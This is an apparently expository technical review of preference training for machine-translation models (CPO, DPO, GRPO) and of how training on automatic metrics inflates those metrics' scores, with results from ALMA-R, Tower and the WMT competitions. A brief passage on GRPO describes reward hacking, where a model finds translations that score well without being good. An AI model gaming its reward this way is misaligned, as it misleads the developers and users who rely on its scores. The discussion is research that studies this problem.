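The best combination used the highest level for the chosen translations, about 105% of the score of ALMA's ordinary output, and the middle level for the rejected ones, about 90%. Results were worse if the chosen translation was only slightly better than the ordinary output, or if the rejected one was either very bad or nearly as good. All nine models still improved, with average scores between 90.4 and 91.3, compared with 89.9 before training.

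| Candidates | 2022, into English, xCOMET | 2022, out of English, xCOMET | 2022, out of English, chrF | 2023, into English, xCOMET | 2023, out of English, xCOMET | 2023, out of English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 87.80 | 91.91 | 49.49 | 88.00 | 86.19 | 47.31 |
| Three systems | 89.95 | 92.75 | 47.69 | 89.77 | 88.09 | 44.29 |
| ALMA's samples, matched scores | 89.35 | 92.69 | 49.02 | 89.33 | 87.94 | 46.65 |
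| ALMA's samples, best combination | 89.58 | 92.87 | 49.11 | 89.36 | 88.50 | 46.48 |

When the candidate translations were ALMA's own samples, its xCOMET score rose nearly as much as when they included GPT-4's translations, and its chrF score fell far less. This matters to developers who can't use a stronger system's output because of cost or license terms.

The researchers picked the best combination by its results on the 2022 test, so the 2023 columns are the fairer check. On the 2023 test, the combination gained 0.56 points over the matched data when translating out of English, but almost nothing when translating into English. The percentages are also specific to xCOMET. ALMA's ordinary output averages 93 on a scale that ends at 100, so no chosen translation could exceed about 107% of that average. With another metric or a weaker model, a developer would have to find the right levels again.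 The researchers used xCOMET to label the data, and no one rated these models' translations by hand.

### Why bad rejections teach little

A developer could avoid label errors almost entirely by damaging a good translation and using the damaged copy as the rejected one. Xu and colleagues tried this with ALMA-R's data. They kept the chosen translations and made the rejected ones by copying them, deleting each word with a probability of 15% and randomly swapping neighboring words.

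| Training | Into English, CometKiwi-XXL | Into English, xCOMET-XXL | Out of English, CometKiwi-XXL | Out of English, xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| CPO, damaged copy rejected | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| CPO, lowest-scoring candidate rejected | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

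Using the damaged copies as rejected translations worked little better than using no rejected translations. ALMA doesn't produce scrambled sentences, so it gains nothing from learning to avoid them. The real candidates gave better results, although some of their labels must be wrong. These results agree with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' finding that very bad rejected translations work less well than moderately bad ones.

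Artificial errors may still be useful if the model really makes them. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, trained GaMS-9B-Instruct, a Slovene language model, to translate from English. The model sometimes answered in the wrong language, stopped partway through, or began with a label such as "Slovene translation:". The researchers created their pairs from its output and that of another model, EuroLLM-9B-Instruct:

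| Rejected translation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| In the wrong language | 22% |
| Less than half as long as the source | 3% |
| A copy of the chosen one with an unwanted label added | 20% |
| Lower CometKiwi-22 score by more than 0.05 | 55% |

Simple rules can identify the first three kinds, and these labels are nearly always right. After training, the share of Wikipedia translations with language or formatting errors fell from 12% to 0.8%. Vajda and colleagues trained on all the pairs together, so the result doesn't show how much the artificial ones contributed.

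### Better pairs from the same pool

The minimum gap of 0.05 in the Slovene data guards against label errors. Together with the rules, it cut 107,000 pairs of translations to about 35,000. Li and colleagues used a far more lenient minimum gap, 0.2 points out of 100, which may help explain why annotators disagreed with so many of their labels. Li and colleagues also required both translations to have 6 to 100 words and to score above 30, so the rejected translation could not be a very poor one.

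For *Tower+*, Rei and colleagues sampled 24 translations per source and scored each with COMET-22, using all the others as references. They then used MetricX-24 and the language model Llama 3.3 to check that the highest-scoring translation was better than the lowest-scoring one. Unlike averaging, this check can reject a pair when the evaluations conflict. They used Llama to assess fluency and how well the translations followed the user's instructions, which they considered it better at than translation metrics.

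A score gap says nothing about what the model already knows. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, add the model's own probabilities to the selection. After sampling 64 translations of each source from ALMA, they take the highest-scoring one, y⁺, as the chosen translation and rate each possible rejected translation y⁻. One version of their formula is

(s⁺ − s⁻) · (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x)),

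where s⁺ and s⁻ are the metric scores. The result is high if the metric sees a large difference and the model currently prefers the worse translation.

Suppose the chosen translation scores 0.90 and has a log probability of −14. Translation A scores 0.60 with a log probability of −30, and B scores 0.80 with −10. The usual rule would pick A as the rejected translation, but the model already gives A a very low probability. The formula gives 0.30 × (−16) = −4.8 for A and 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 for B. Cui and colleagues discard pairs with negative values, so only the pair with B remains. They report that their method produces better translations from less data than methods that use only metric scores.

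The method risks preferring the worse translation, because it looks for cases where the model and the metric disagree, and in some of these the model will be right. As written, the formula also favors pairs whose chosen translation is longer than the rejected one, because log probabilities add up over words, so longer translations tend to have lower totals. ALMA-R's data already has this imbalance.

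Using several pairs per source, as in M²PO, also gets more from a pool. Alternatively, a person can correct the model's translation, with the corrected version used as the chosen translation and the original as the rejected one. *Tower+* includes such pairs from professional linguists, and *CAPO* (2025) takes them from two existing collections of corrected translations, with 100 pairs per direction. The chosen translation is then always partly human, as in the experiment that damaged ALMA. But an editor leaves most of the wording alone, so the two translations differ mainly where the editor saw a problem, and style should be less of a clue to which one was chosen.

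### Putting the pairs in order

Developers usually shuffle their training pairs. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) instead starts with the easy pairs, those whose chosen and rejected translations are least alike. It measures similarity by averaging BLEU, COMET-22 and METEOR, another metric based on word overlap. Each later pass through the data also starts with the easy pairs, so that the model doesn't forget them.

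The researchers took their triplets from the preference data of X-ALMA, a successor to ALMA-R, and tested the order on translation between English and six Romance languages. Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2 9B gained the most with CPO. Its COMET score rose from 87.43 to 87.85 out of English and from 87.76 to 88.49 into English, and its BLEU score rose by 2.7 and 3.9 points respectively. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, also scored the ordered version higher, at 87.99 against 85.40 out of English and 93.99 against 92.08 into English.

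Across all models and training objectives, the new order was significantly better in 13 of 20 configurations and worse in three. It did not improve results with one variant of DPO. GemmaX2, which its developers had already specialized for translation, benefited less than the other models. With CPO, its BLEU scores rose, but its COMET score for translation out of English fell from 89.04 to 88.87. Dragomir and colleagues trained GemmaX2 for only one pass, so the order never restarted and its results measure only the effect of sorting.

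## Training on the triplets and what it gains

The gains from training on preference pairs depend on the training objective. On both MT-Pref and ALMA-R's data, plain DPO gave mixed or poor results, while objectives that also raise the probability of the chosen translation improved most metrics. These gains were all measured with automatic metrics. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that only human evaluation could confirm theirs, and the human evaluation of ALMA-R covered only one language direction.

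### From DPO to CPO

DPO uses two copies of the model. One copy, π, changes during training. The other, π₀, stays frozen and is called the reference model, although it has nothing to do with reference translations. For a source x with chosen translation y⁺ and rejected translation y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant, 0.1 in ALMA-R's case. Each ratio measures how much more probable a translation has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen translation gains on the rejected one.

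Running two models takes twice the memory and roughly twice the computation in the forward pass. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced π₀ with a uniform model U, which gives every translation the same probability. The two reference terms are then equal and cancel, leaving

−log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) ).

CPO adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen translation, with a weight λ that Xu and colleagues set to 1:

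CPO loss = −log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) ) − λ log π(y⁺ | x).

The saving is smaller than it sounds, because a developer can compute the frozen model's probabilities once, before training, and store them. DPO also uses those probabilities to allow for the lower probabilities of longer translations, by comparing each translation's probability with the one the frozen model gave it. Without that comparison, a pair whose chosen translation is the longer one tends to start with a higher loss and to change the model more. This may add to the wordiness that Agrawal and colleagues noticed after training on ALMA-R's data.

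Xu and colleagues justify the uniform model with a theorem that the first term of CPO is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss. Lowering that term therefore lowers the bound. The proof assumes an ideal reference model that gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, whereas in ordinary DPO the reference model is the model before training.

The assumption makes the theorem weak. Let m be log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), and let p be the probability that the ideal model gives the rejected translation. The theorem then amounts to

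log(p^β + e^(−βm)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−βm)),

which holds because p is at most 1. But a model that gives the chosen translation a probability of 1 has none left for the rejected one, so p must be 0. The constant in the theorem is then infinite, and in the limit the left side is just −βm. This version of the DPO loss has no minimum and doesn't depend on the starting model. The theorem gives little reason to expect CPO to behave like ordinary DPO, so the case for CPO rests on experiments.

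### How the loss can improve while both translations become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two translations' log probabilities, so it can fall even if both translations become less likely. In the shop example, the rejected translation is "The shop will stay closed" and the chosen one adds "until further notice". The table illustrates this with invented log probabilities for the pair before training and for two possible outcomes after it, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1.

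| | Before | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | −8 | −13 | −7 |
| Rest of the chosen translation | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| Rest of the rejected translation | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Whole chosen translation | −12 | −16 | −10 |
| Whole rejected translation | −9 | −23 | −17 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CPO, first term | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CPO, likelihood term | 12 | 16 | 10 |
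| CPO, total | 12.85 | 16.40 | 10.40 |

In both outcomes the model learns to continue the sentence rather than stop. In outcome 1 it also becomes about 55 times less likely to produce the chosen translation, because the probability of the shared opening drops. DPO gives the two outcomes the same loss because the opening contributes equally to both translations and cancels out. The lost probability goes to other sentences, and the triplet contains no information about their quality.

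Translation is especially prone to this problem because the two translations in a pair often share most of their words. When training lowers the probability of the rejected translation, it easily lowers the probability of the shared words too, and DPO's loss does nothing to prevent this. CPO's likelihood term counteracts it by raising the total loss from 12.85 to 16.40 in outcome 1 and lowering it to 10.40 in outcome 2.

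The likelihood term also has a much stronger effect on the chosen translation than the first term does. If the log probability of that translation rises by 1, the likelihood term falls by 1, while the first term falls by at most 0.1. CPO is therefore close to SFT on the chosen translations, with a mild push away from the rejected ones.

### Results on MT-Pref

Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B on MT-Pref with five objectives. The preference runs made three passes over the data, and training took four to five hours on two Nvidia A100 processors. They tested on WMT's 2023 texts for German, Russian and Chinese paired with English. For 400 sources whose translations the linguists rated, the last column of the table shows how often the model gives a higher probability to the linguist's favorite translation than to the one rated lowest.

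| Training | Out of English, chrF | Out of English, COMET | Out of English, MetricX (lower is better) | Into English, chrF | Into English, COMET | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 1.78 | 58.87 | 82.77 | 53.25% |
| SFT on chosen translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 1.92 | 59.30 | 82.79 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 1.44 | 58.34 | 83.05 | 59.50% |
| SFT, then DPO | 53.27 | 84.85 | 1.73 | 59.86 | 83.18 | 59.25% |
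| DPO with likelihood term | 52.42 | 84.99 | 1.58 | 59.43 | 83.16 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 1.59 | 59.62 | 83.14 | 59.50% |

For translation out of English, CPO improved both COMET and chrF, while plain DPO raised COMET less than half as much and lowered chrF to 49.90. Plain DPO training lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected translations, as in outcome 1, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that this is why its translations were worse.

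The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Plain DPO has the best MetricX score of the six versions in both directions, and its xCOMET score for translation out of English rose from 85.32 to 86.14, nearly as much as with CPO (86.43). Much of the chrF loss comes from English–Chinese, where chrF fell from 37.34 to 33.02 and COMET fell from 84.98 to 84.64, but MetricX improved. The falling probabilities clearly changed the wording, but the metrics give conflicting evidence on whether the translations got worse.

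The three versions that combine a preference objective with SFT, either as a first stage or as a likelihood term, are within 0.2 COMET points of each other, so CPO's main advantage over the other two is that it takes less compute to train. SFT alone improved chrF but not COMET, which suggests that the rejected translations do help.

The rejected translations contributed little to agreement with the linguists. SFT, which uses only the chosen translations, raised agreement by 5.25 percentage points, and CPO added one more point, or four of the 400 sources. Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a model translates. ALMA-13B-R agrees with the linguists 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, but its COMET score for translation out of English is 84.95.

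CPO also improved the larger TowerInstruct-13B, from 85.17 to 85.59 COMET out of English and from 83.18 to 83.49 into English. This put it level with GPT-3.5 (85.56 and 83.48) but behind GPT-4 (86.01 and 83.69) and Google Translate (86.44 and 84.07).

On FLORES, which tests all nine of MT-Pref's languages paired with English, the gains were smaller:

| Model | Out of English, COMET before and after CPO | Into English, COMET before and after CPO |
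|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B | 88.51 → 88.81 | 88.28 → 88.32 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 88.89 → 89.15 | 88.50 → 88.51 |

To see how much data CPO needs, Agrawal and colleagues trained the 7B model on 200 to 1,000 sources per direction, in steps of 200. COMET scores leveled off at 400 sources for translation into English but were still rising at 1,000 for translation out of English. The researchers suggest that the model saw much less text in other languages during its original training, so it has more to learn about writing them.

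Cheap labels matter less when the gains stop so early. One expert working at the pace and pay of MT-Pref's linguists could rate five translations of each of 400 sources in about 21 hours per language direction, for roughly $420.

### Results on ALMA-R's data

Xu and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and CPO on their own triplets. They started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, made a single pass over the data and trained only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. The table shows average scores on the WMT 2021 and 2022 tests, including those of GPT-4 and the winning WMT systems.

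| System | Out of English, CometKiwi-XXL | Out of English, COMET-22 | Out of English, BLEU | Into English, CometKiwi-XXL | Into English, COMET-22 | Into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 82.66 | 87.00 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 84.59 | 35.82 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 87.07 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 85.01 | 36.53 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 86.77 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 84.55 | 35.28 |
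| DPO with likelihood term | 84.74 | – | – | 82.42 | – | – |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 87.74 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 85.21 | 35.45 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 87.68 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 85.63 | 37.09 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 88.40 | 38.98 | 81.19 | 85.60 | 43.55 |

Plain DPO slightly lowered every score. Adding the likelihood term to DPO accounts for nearly all of CPO's advantage over plain DPO when translating into English, and almost three quarters of it when translating out of English. The likelihood term alone (the SFT row) did not raise CometKiwi-XXL out of English, so the improvement there needs both parts of the loss, even though the preference term is the weaker one.

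Xu and colleagues say that ALMA-R matches or exceeds GPT-4 and the WMT winners. For translation out of English, this is true on CometKiwi-XXL, one of the two metrics used to label the training data. On COMET-22, which was not used for labeling, ALMA-R ties with GPT-4 out of English but scores below the WMT winners, and into English it scores below both.

In translation out of English, however, CPO lowered BLEU by almost 5 points, with losses in all five languages. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is outdated because advanced models can express the same meaning in many ways. The human references in the candidate pool are another likely cause, since Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reversed a similar loss in chrF by removing them.

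ALMA-R improved on BLEURT, which is not in the COMET family. Its average score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English.

### How large a difference matters

A gain of 0.7 points is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with the metric about differences of that size. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues estimated this in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), using a private collection of human evaluations covering 6,530 pairs of translation systems and 94 languages. For each size of difference in metric score, they took the 300 closest pairs and counted how often the metric and the human ratings favored the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results.

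The table shows the difference each metric needs to reach a given level of agreement. The row for CometKiwi-XXL comes from Xu and colleagues' paper.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
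| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

These percentages differ from statistical significance. A significance test checks whether a difference could be due to the choice of test sentences, and with enough sentences even a tiny difference can be significant. Kocmi and colleagues found that as a test set grows, the size of the difference stays about the same while the p-value shrinks. Agrawal and colleagues' gains from CPO are statistically significant on COMET, but this alone does not mean readers would notice them.

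We can apply the thresholds to the results above, assuming that MT-Pref's COMET scores are COMET-22 scores.

| Change after training | Difference | People would agree (our estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B, CPO, out of English, COMET | +0.73 | 85% |
| TowerInstruct-7B, CPO, into English, COMET | +0.37 | 71% |
| TowerInstruct-7B, CPO, FLORES into English, COMET | +0.04 | 51% |
| TowerInstruct-7B, DPO, out of English, COMET | +0.32 | 68% |
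| TowerInstruct-7B, DPO, out of English, chrF | −2.35 | 86% |
| ALMA-R, out of English, CometKiwi-XXL | +3.08 | 94% |
| ALMA-R, out of English, COMET-22 | +0.74 | 86% |
| ALMA-R, out of English, BLEURT-20 | +1.02 | 79% |
| ALMA-R, out of English, BLEU | −4.84 | 85–90% |

Training with CPO on MT-Pref probably improves translation out of English. The gains into English are less certain, and on FLORES the gain is no more likely to be real than not.

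The ALMA-R rows contradict each other. COMET-22 implies an 86% chance that people would prefer the trained model, while BLEU implies at least an 85% chance that they would prefer the untrained one. COMET-22 is the more accurate metric overall, but BLEU is weak mainly at comparing unrelated systems, and ALMA and ALMA-R are two versions of the same system. Kocmi and colleagues found that people agreed with a 2-point BLEU difference about 90% of the time for two versions of the same system, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems.

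The contradiction probably arises because the thresholds describe ordinary development, where a better system tends to improve on every metric. Preference training with metric labels targets some metrics directly, so their scores may rise more than quality does. Kocmi and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with a metric that helped to train it, which makes 94% for CometKiwi-XXL the least trustworthy figure in the table. BLEU could just as easily be underrating a model that has learned different but equally good wording.

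Almost none of the translation systems in their data use large language models, and metrics may behave differently on those that do. COMET-22 agreed with people on 81.5% of system pairs from 2019 to 2021 but on only 71.1% of those from 2022 and 2023, perhaps because newer systems are closer in quality. The percentages for today's models may therefore be lower than those in the table.

### From preference pairs to metric rewards

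Later developers have moved away from plain DPO. For *Tower+*, Rei and colleagues found that DPO gave little or no improvement in translation over SFT, and chose weighted preference optimization (WPO) instead. WPO gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce, so training concentrates on mistakes the model actually makes. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, this stage improved translation, conversation and instruction following. Some of the translation pairs came from professional linguists, so the improvement can't be credited to metric labels alone.

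By 2026, many developers were using metric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, without building a dataset of pairs first. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, much of it with COMET or CometKiwi as the reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each source, the current model samples a group of translations, and a metric gives each one a reward Rᵢ. As *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the algorithm then computes an advantage for each translation,

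Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. It limits how far the model can move in one step, and a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy.

If four translations score 80, 84, 86 and 90, their advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Unlike a triplet, these advantages use all four translations and the differences between their scores. The model also generates the translations during training, so they reflect its current mistakes. But the metric must score new translations throughout training, which rules out human raters in practice.

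Dividing by the standard deviation also brings back the problem of ties. Scores of 89.5, 89.9, 90.1 and 90.5 produce the same four advantages as 85, 89, 91 and 95, although the first four translations may be equally good and their score differences just noise. The advantages are zero only if all the scores are identical.

Developers often combine several rewards, much as ALMA-R and MT-Pref combined metrics for their labels:

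- Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists MetricX-24, an automatic version of MQM, chrF and a general reward model.
- *CAT-Translate* (2026), on compact Japanese–English models, pairs MetricX-24 with BLEU, which rewards the correct translation of specific terms, and adds further rewards to make up for the weaknesses of both.
- Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) replaces a single overall score with a language model that rates accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately.

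The lexical metrics in the first two may help to prevent the kind of drop in overlap that ALMA-R and plain DPO showed.

*Tower+* also includes a GRPO stage, which brought no measurable gain in translation. The stage rewarded the model for following instructions, such as converting dates to another format, and for identifying the better of two translations. It didn't use metric rewards, so the result gives little evidence about how well they work.

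Tencent's models have since scored well above *Tower+*. On translations of 5,000 real-world texts, scored by Tencent's own automatic judge, *Hy-MT3* reports 91.3 points for its largest model and 84.6 for the 72-billion-parameter version of *Tower+*. The report doesn't describe how Tencent trained the new models, so the lead is not evidence for any particular training objective.

GRPO uses the metric at every step, so the model has many chances to find translations that score well without being good. This is known as reward hacking, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) proposes a reward designed to reduce it.

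## What goes wrong when the labelling metric becomes the target

A metric used in training a model is unreliable for evaluating that model, because the score rises whether the model has learned to translate better or to repeat the metric's mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference.

### Direct and indirect interference

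An ordinary evaluation computes

M(x, h(x), r),

where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference it computes

M(x, h(x; M′), r),

where the translation itself depends on M′, which is either the same metric or a related one. Interference is direct if a metric picks among finished translations, and indirect if it shapes the model through its training. Preference training on metric labels is therefore indirect. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more.

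They tested direct interference with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The translation model Tower-v2-7B produced 20 translations of each source, and a metric compared each one with the others as if those were references. The translation with the best average score became the output. These are the results for English–Chinese on WMT's 2023 test:

| Chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi-22 | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
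|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

Each metric's score is highest when outputs are chosen by that metric. Choosing by COMET raises COMET by 1.16 points but lowers chrF by 3.48. A COMET gain of that size normally means that people would prefer the new output more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi and MetricX also improve, so a developer who avoided COMET and evaluated with either of them would still see a gain. COMET and BLEURT give conflicting results in this translation direction, but in the other three that Pombal and colleagues tested, choosing by one also raised the other.

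Selecting translations by one metric also raises the scores of related metrics. Suppose a metric's scores for the 20 translations follow a bell curve. The highest score is then 1.87 standard deviations above the average, but if the metric's correlation with true quality is r, the chosen translation is only 1.87r standard deviations better than average. A second metric that has a correlation of c with the first will show a gain of 1.87c. With r = 0.4 and c = 0.75 (the correlation Pombal and colleagues found between COMET and BLEURT), the first metric shows a gain of 1.87 and the second 1.40, while the true gain is 0.75. The second metric's gain is closer to the true gain but still nearly twice as large. These gains are relative to an average sample, so the gain over greedy decoding, which is usually better than average, is smaller.

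The same distortion appears in single segments. When Pombal and colleagues compared greedy output from the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of segments. When they compared COMET-chosen output with greedy output from the smaller model, agreement fell to about 63%. Where the two translations had equal chrF scores, the COMET-chosen translation scored almost 2 points higher on COMET on average.

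They found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores in WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data when they compared a Tower system, which used COMET in decoding, with GPT-4, which did not. The two systems differ in many other ways, so decoding with COMET may not explain all of the distortion.

### Training data chosen by a metric

Pombal and colleagues' test of indirect interference is closer to preference training. They trained Gemma 2B, a small general model, on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from 10 million, either at random or by highest score on one QE metric.

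| Data chosen by | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi-22 | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 26.57 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET-XL | 26.13 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX-23 | 24.04 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Again each metric gives its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, even though no metric was used to produce the translations after training. The three metrics therefore can't show which selection is best. But most metrics score all three above a random selection, so the gains are probably partly real.

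The xCOMET row matters most because xCOMET supplied all of MT-Pref's labels and half of each ALMA-R label. In that row, the xCOMET score rose by 5.28 points, while CometKiwi rose by only 0.75 and BLEURT fell.

Indirect interference should be weaker than direct interference, including when the training data are preference pairs. In MBR decoding, the metric scores the same translations it was used to select, so any error that raised a translation's score, even a random one, also inflates the evaluation. A trained model translates new text, so only metric errors that follow a pattern can carry over, such as a bonus for certain words or longer sentences. Preference training may teach these patterns more effectively than filtering does, because the rejected translations also show the model what the metric scores poorly. Pombal and colleagues did not test this. They leave preference training to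 future work, citing a lack of human ratings for such models.

### Tower at WMT 2024

The best-known case of interference in a public competition involves Unbabel, the company that develops both COMET and Tower. In 2024 it entered a 70-billion-parameter Tower model that used COMET for MBR decoding. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entry came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, while human annotators put it in the top group of machine systems for eight.

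Even eight overstates Tower's success, because the top groups often contain several systems. The table covers the nine language pairs that annotators scored from 0 to 100, and Tower had the highest human score outright in only one of them.

| Language pair | Tower | Machine system with the highest human score |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 91.6 | Tower, 91.6 |
| English–Chinese | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 |
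| English–Ukrainian | 89.8 | Claude 3.5, 90.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.2 | Claude 3.5, 93.0 |
| English–Hindi | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 |
| English–Russian | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.7 | Online-B, 91.1 |
| English–Icelandic | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 |
| English–Spanish | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 |

The metrics overrated Tower, but it was still a strong system, and most of the gaps are small. In English–Spanish, however, human raters scored four machine systems higher than the one the metrics ranked first.

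The automatic ranking averaged MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-XL, so the organizers' suggestion that it used "the same metric (COMET)" as Tower did isn't quite right. CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family, but MetricX is Google's and starts from a different language model. Each metric's scores were first rescaled so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Tower's average was 1.0 in every language pair, so it must have come first, or very nearly first, on both metrics. The case therefore supports the finding that interference spreads to related metrics, and it suggests that a metric from another company may offer little protection.

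### Correcting the scores with MINTAdjust

Pombal and colleagues used the Tower case to test a correction, MINTAdjust. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations that no metric has influenced, such as Tower's greedy output, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model, here a random forest of 1,000 small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
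3. Score the affected translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the predicted ones.

The prediction estimates what COMET would have given a translation that it had not chosen. The method needs no human ratings.

MINTAdjust's improvement over COMET is tiny, with soft pairwise accuracy rising from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all comparisons between Tower and another system. In comparisons with the strongest commercial models, accuracy rose from 0.6775 to 0.6846. For English–Ukrainian, it fell from 0.81 to 0.72. One likely reason is that the metrics used for the prediction are themselves inflated, as Pombal and colleagues acknowledge.

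A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations did better, at 0.866. However, it was the best of 18 combinations on the same test, and a plain average of the same metrics' rescaled scores reached 0.846. Choosing suitable metrics seems to have helped more than the correction did.

A weak metric can still help detect an inflated score if it doesn't share the inflated metric's errors. On average, chrF was by far the worst metric (0.596), but it ranked Tower more accurately than every neural metric and MINTAdjust in four of the 11 language pairs. One of these was English–Japanese, where chrF reached 0.77 and COMET 0.55.

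Pombal and colleagues also suggest that competitions could reserve some metrics for evaluation and let developers use only the others. They add that this would work only if the two groups were not closely related, which is rarely true of today's neural metrics.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, WMT changed its automatic ranking to combine CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24 with two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, prompted to act as judges. WMT included the judges to reduce the advantage of systems that use a metric to choose their output. But Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, note that some entrants had already used the same judging method as a reward in training.

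The 2025 ranking shows a similar pattern to Tower's. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in English–Czech and in English–Egyptian Arabic, but not according to the judges. The scores for Egyptian Arabic show the split:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | Command A | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
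| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead, while both judges put Gemini ahead. GPT-4.1 may favor its own output, but it scored Gemini even higher. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall because three of the five scores come from trained metrics. One would expect this pattern from a system tuned on such metrics, but also if the metrics wrongly penalize Egyptian dialect and reward more standard Arabic. The preliminary ranking contains no human scores, so it can't show whether people would agree with the metrics or the judges.

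That year, annotators rated only some of the systems, typically 18 per language pair, which the organizers chose by automatic score. A system that had not been tuned on metrics could therefore lose its place in the human evaluation to one that had. For the systems left out, the automatic ranking was the official result. WMT plans to have people rate nearly every system in 2026, which would remove this filter.

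Trained metrics did badly on the 2025 translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared the metrics' rankings with human scores for eight systems' translations of about 200 source paragraphs in each of two language pairs. The best QE metric, CometKiwi-XXL, had a Kendall's τ of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian. If there were no ties, it would have ordered 53% and 54% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Language models that compared the translations two at a time reached a τ of up to 0.23 and 0.31.

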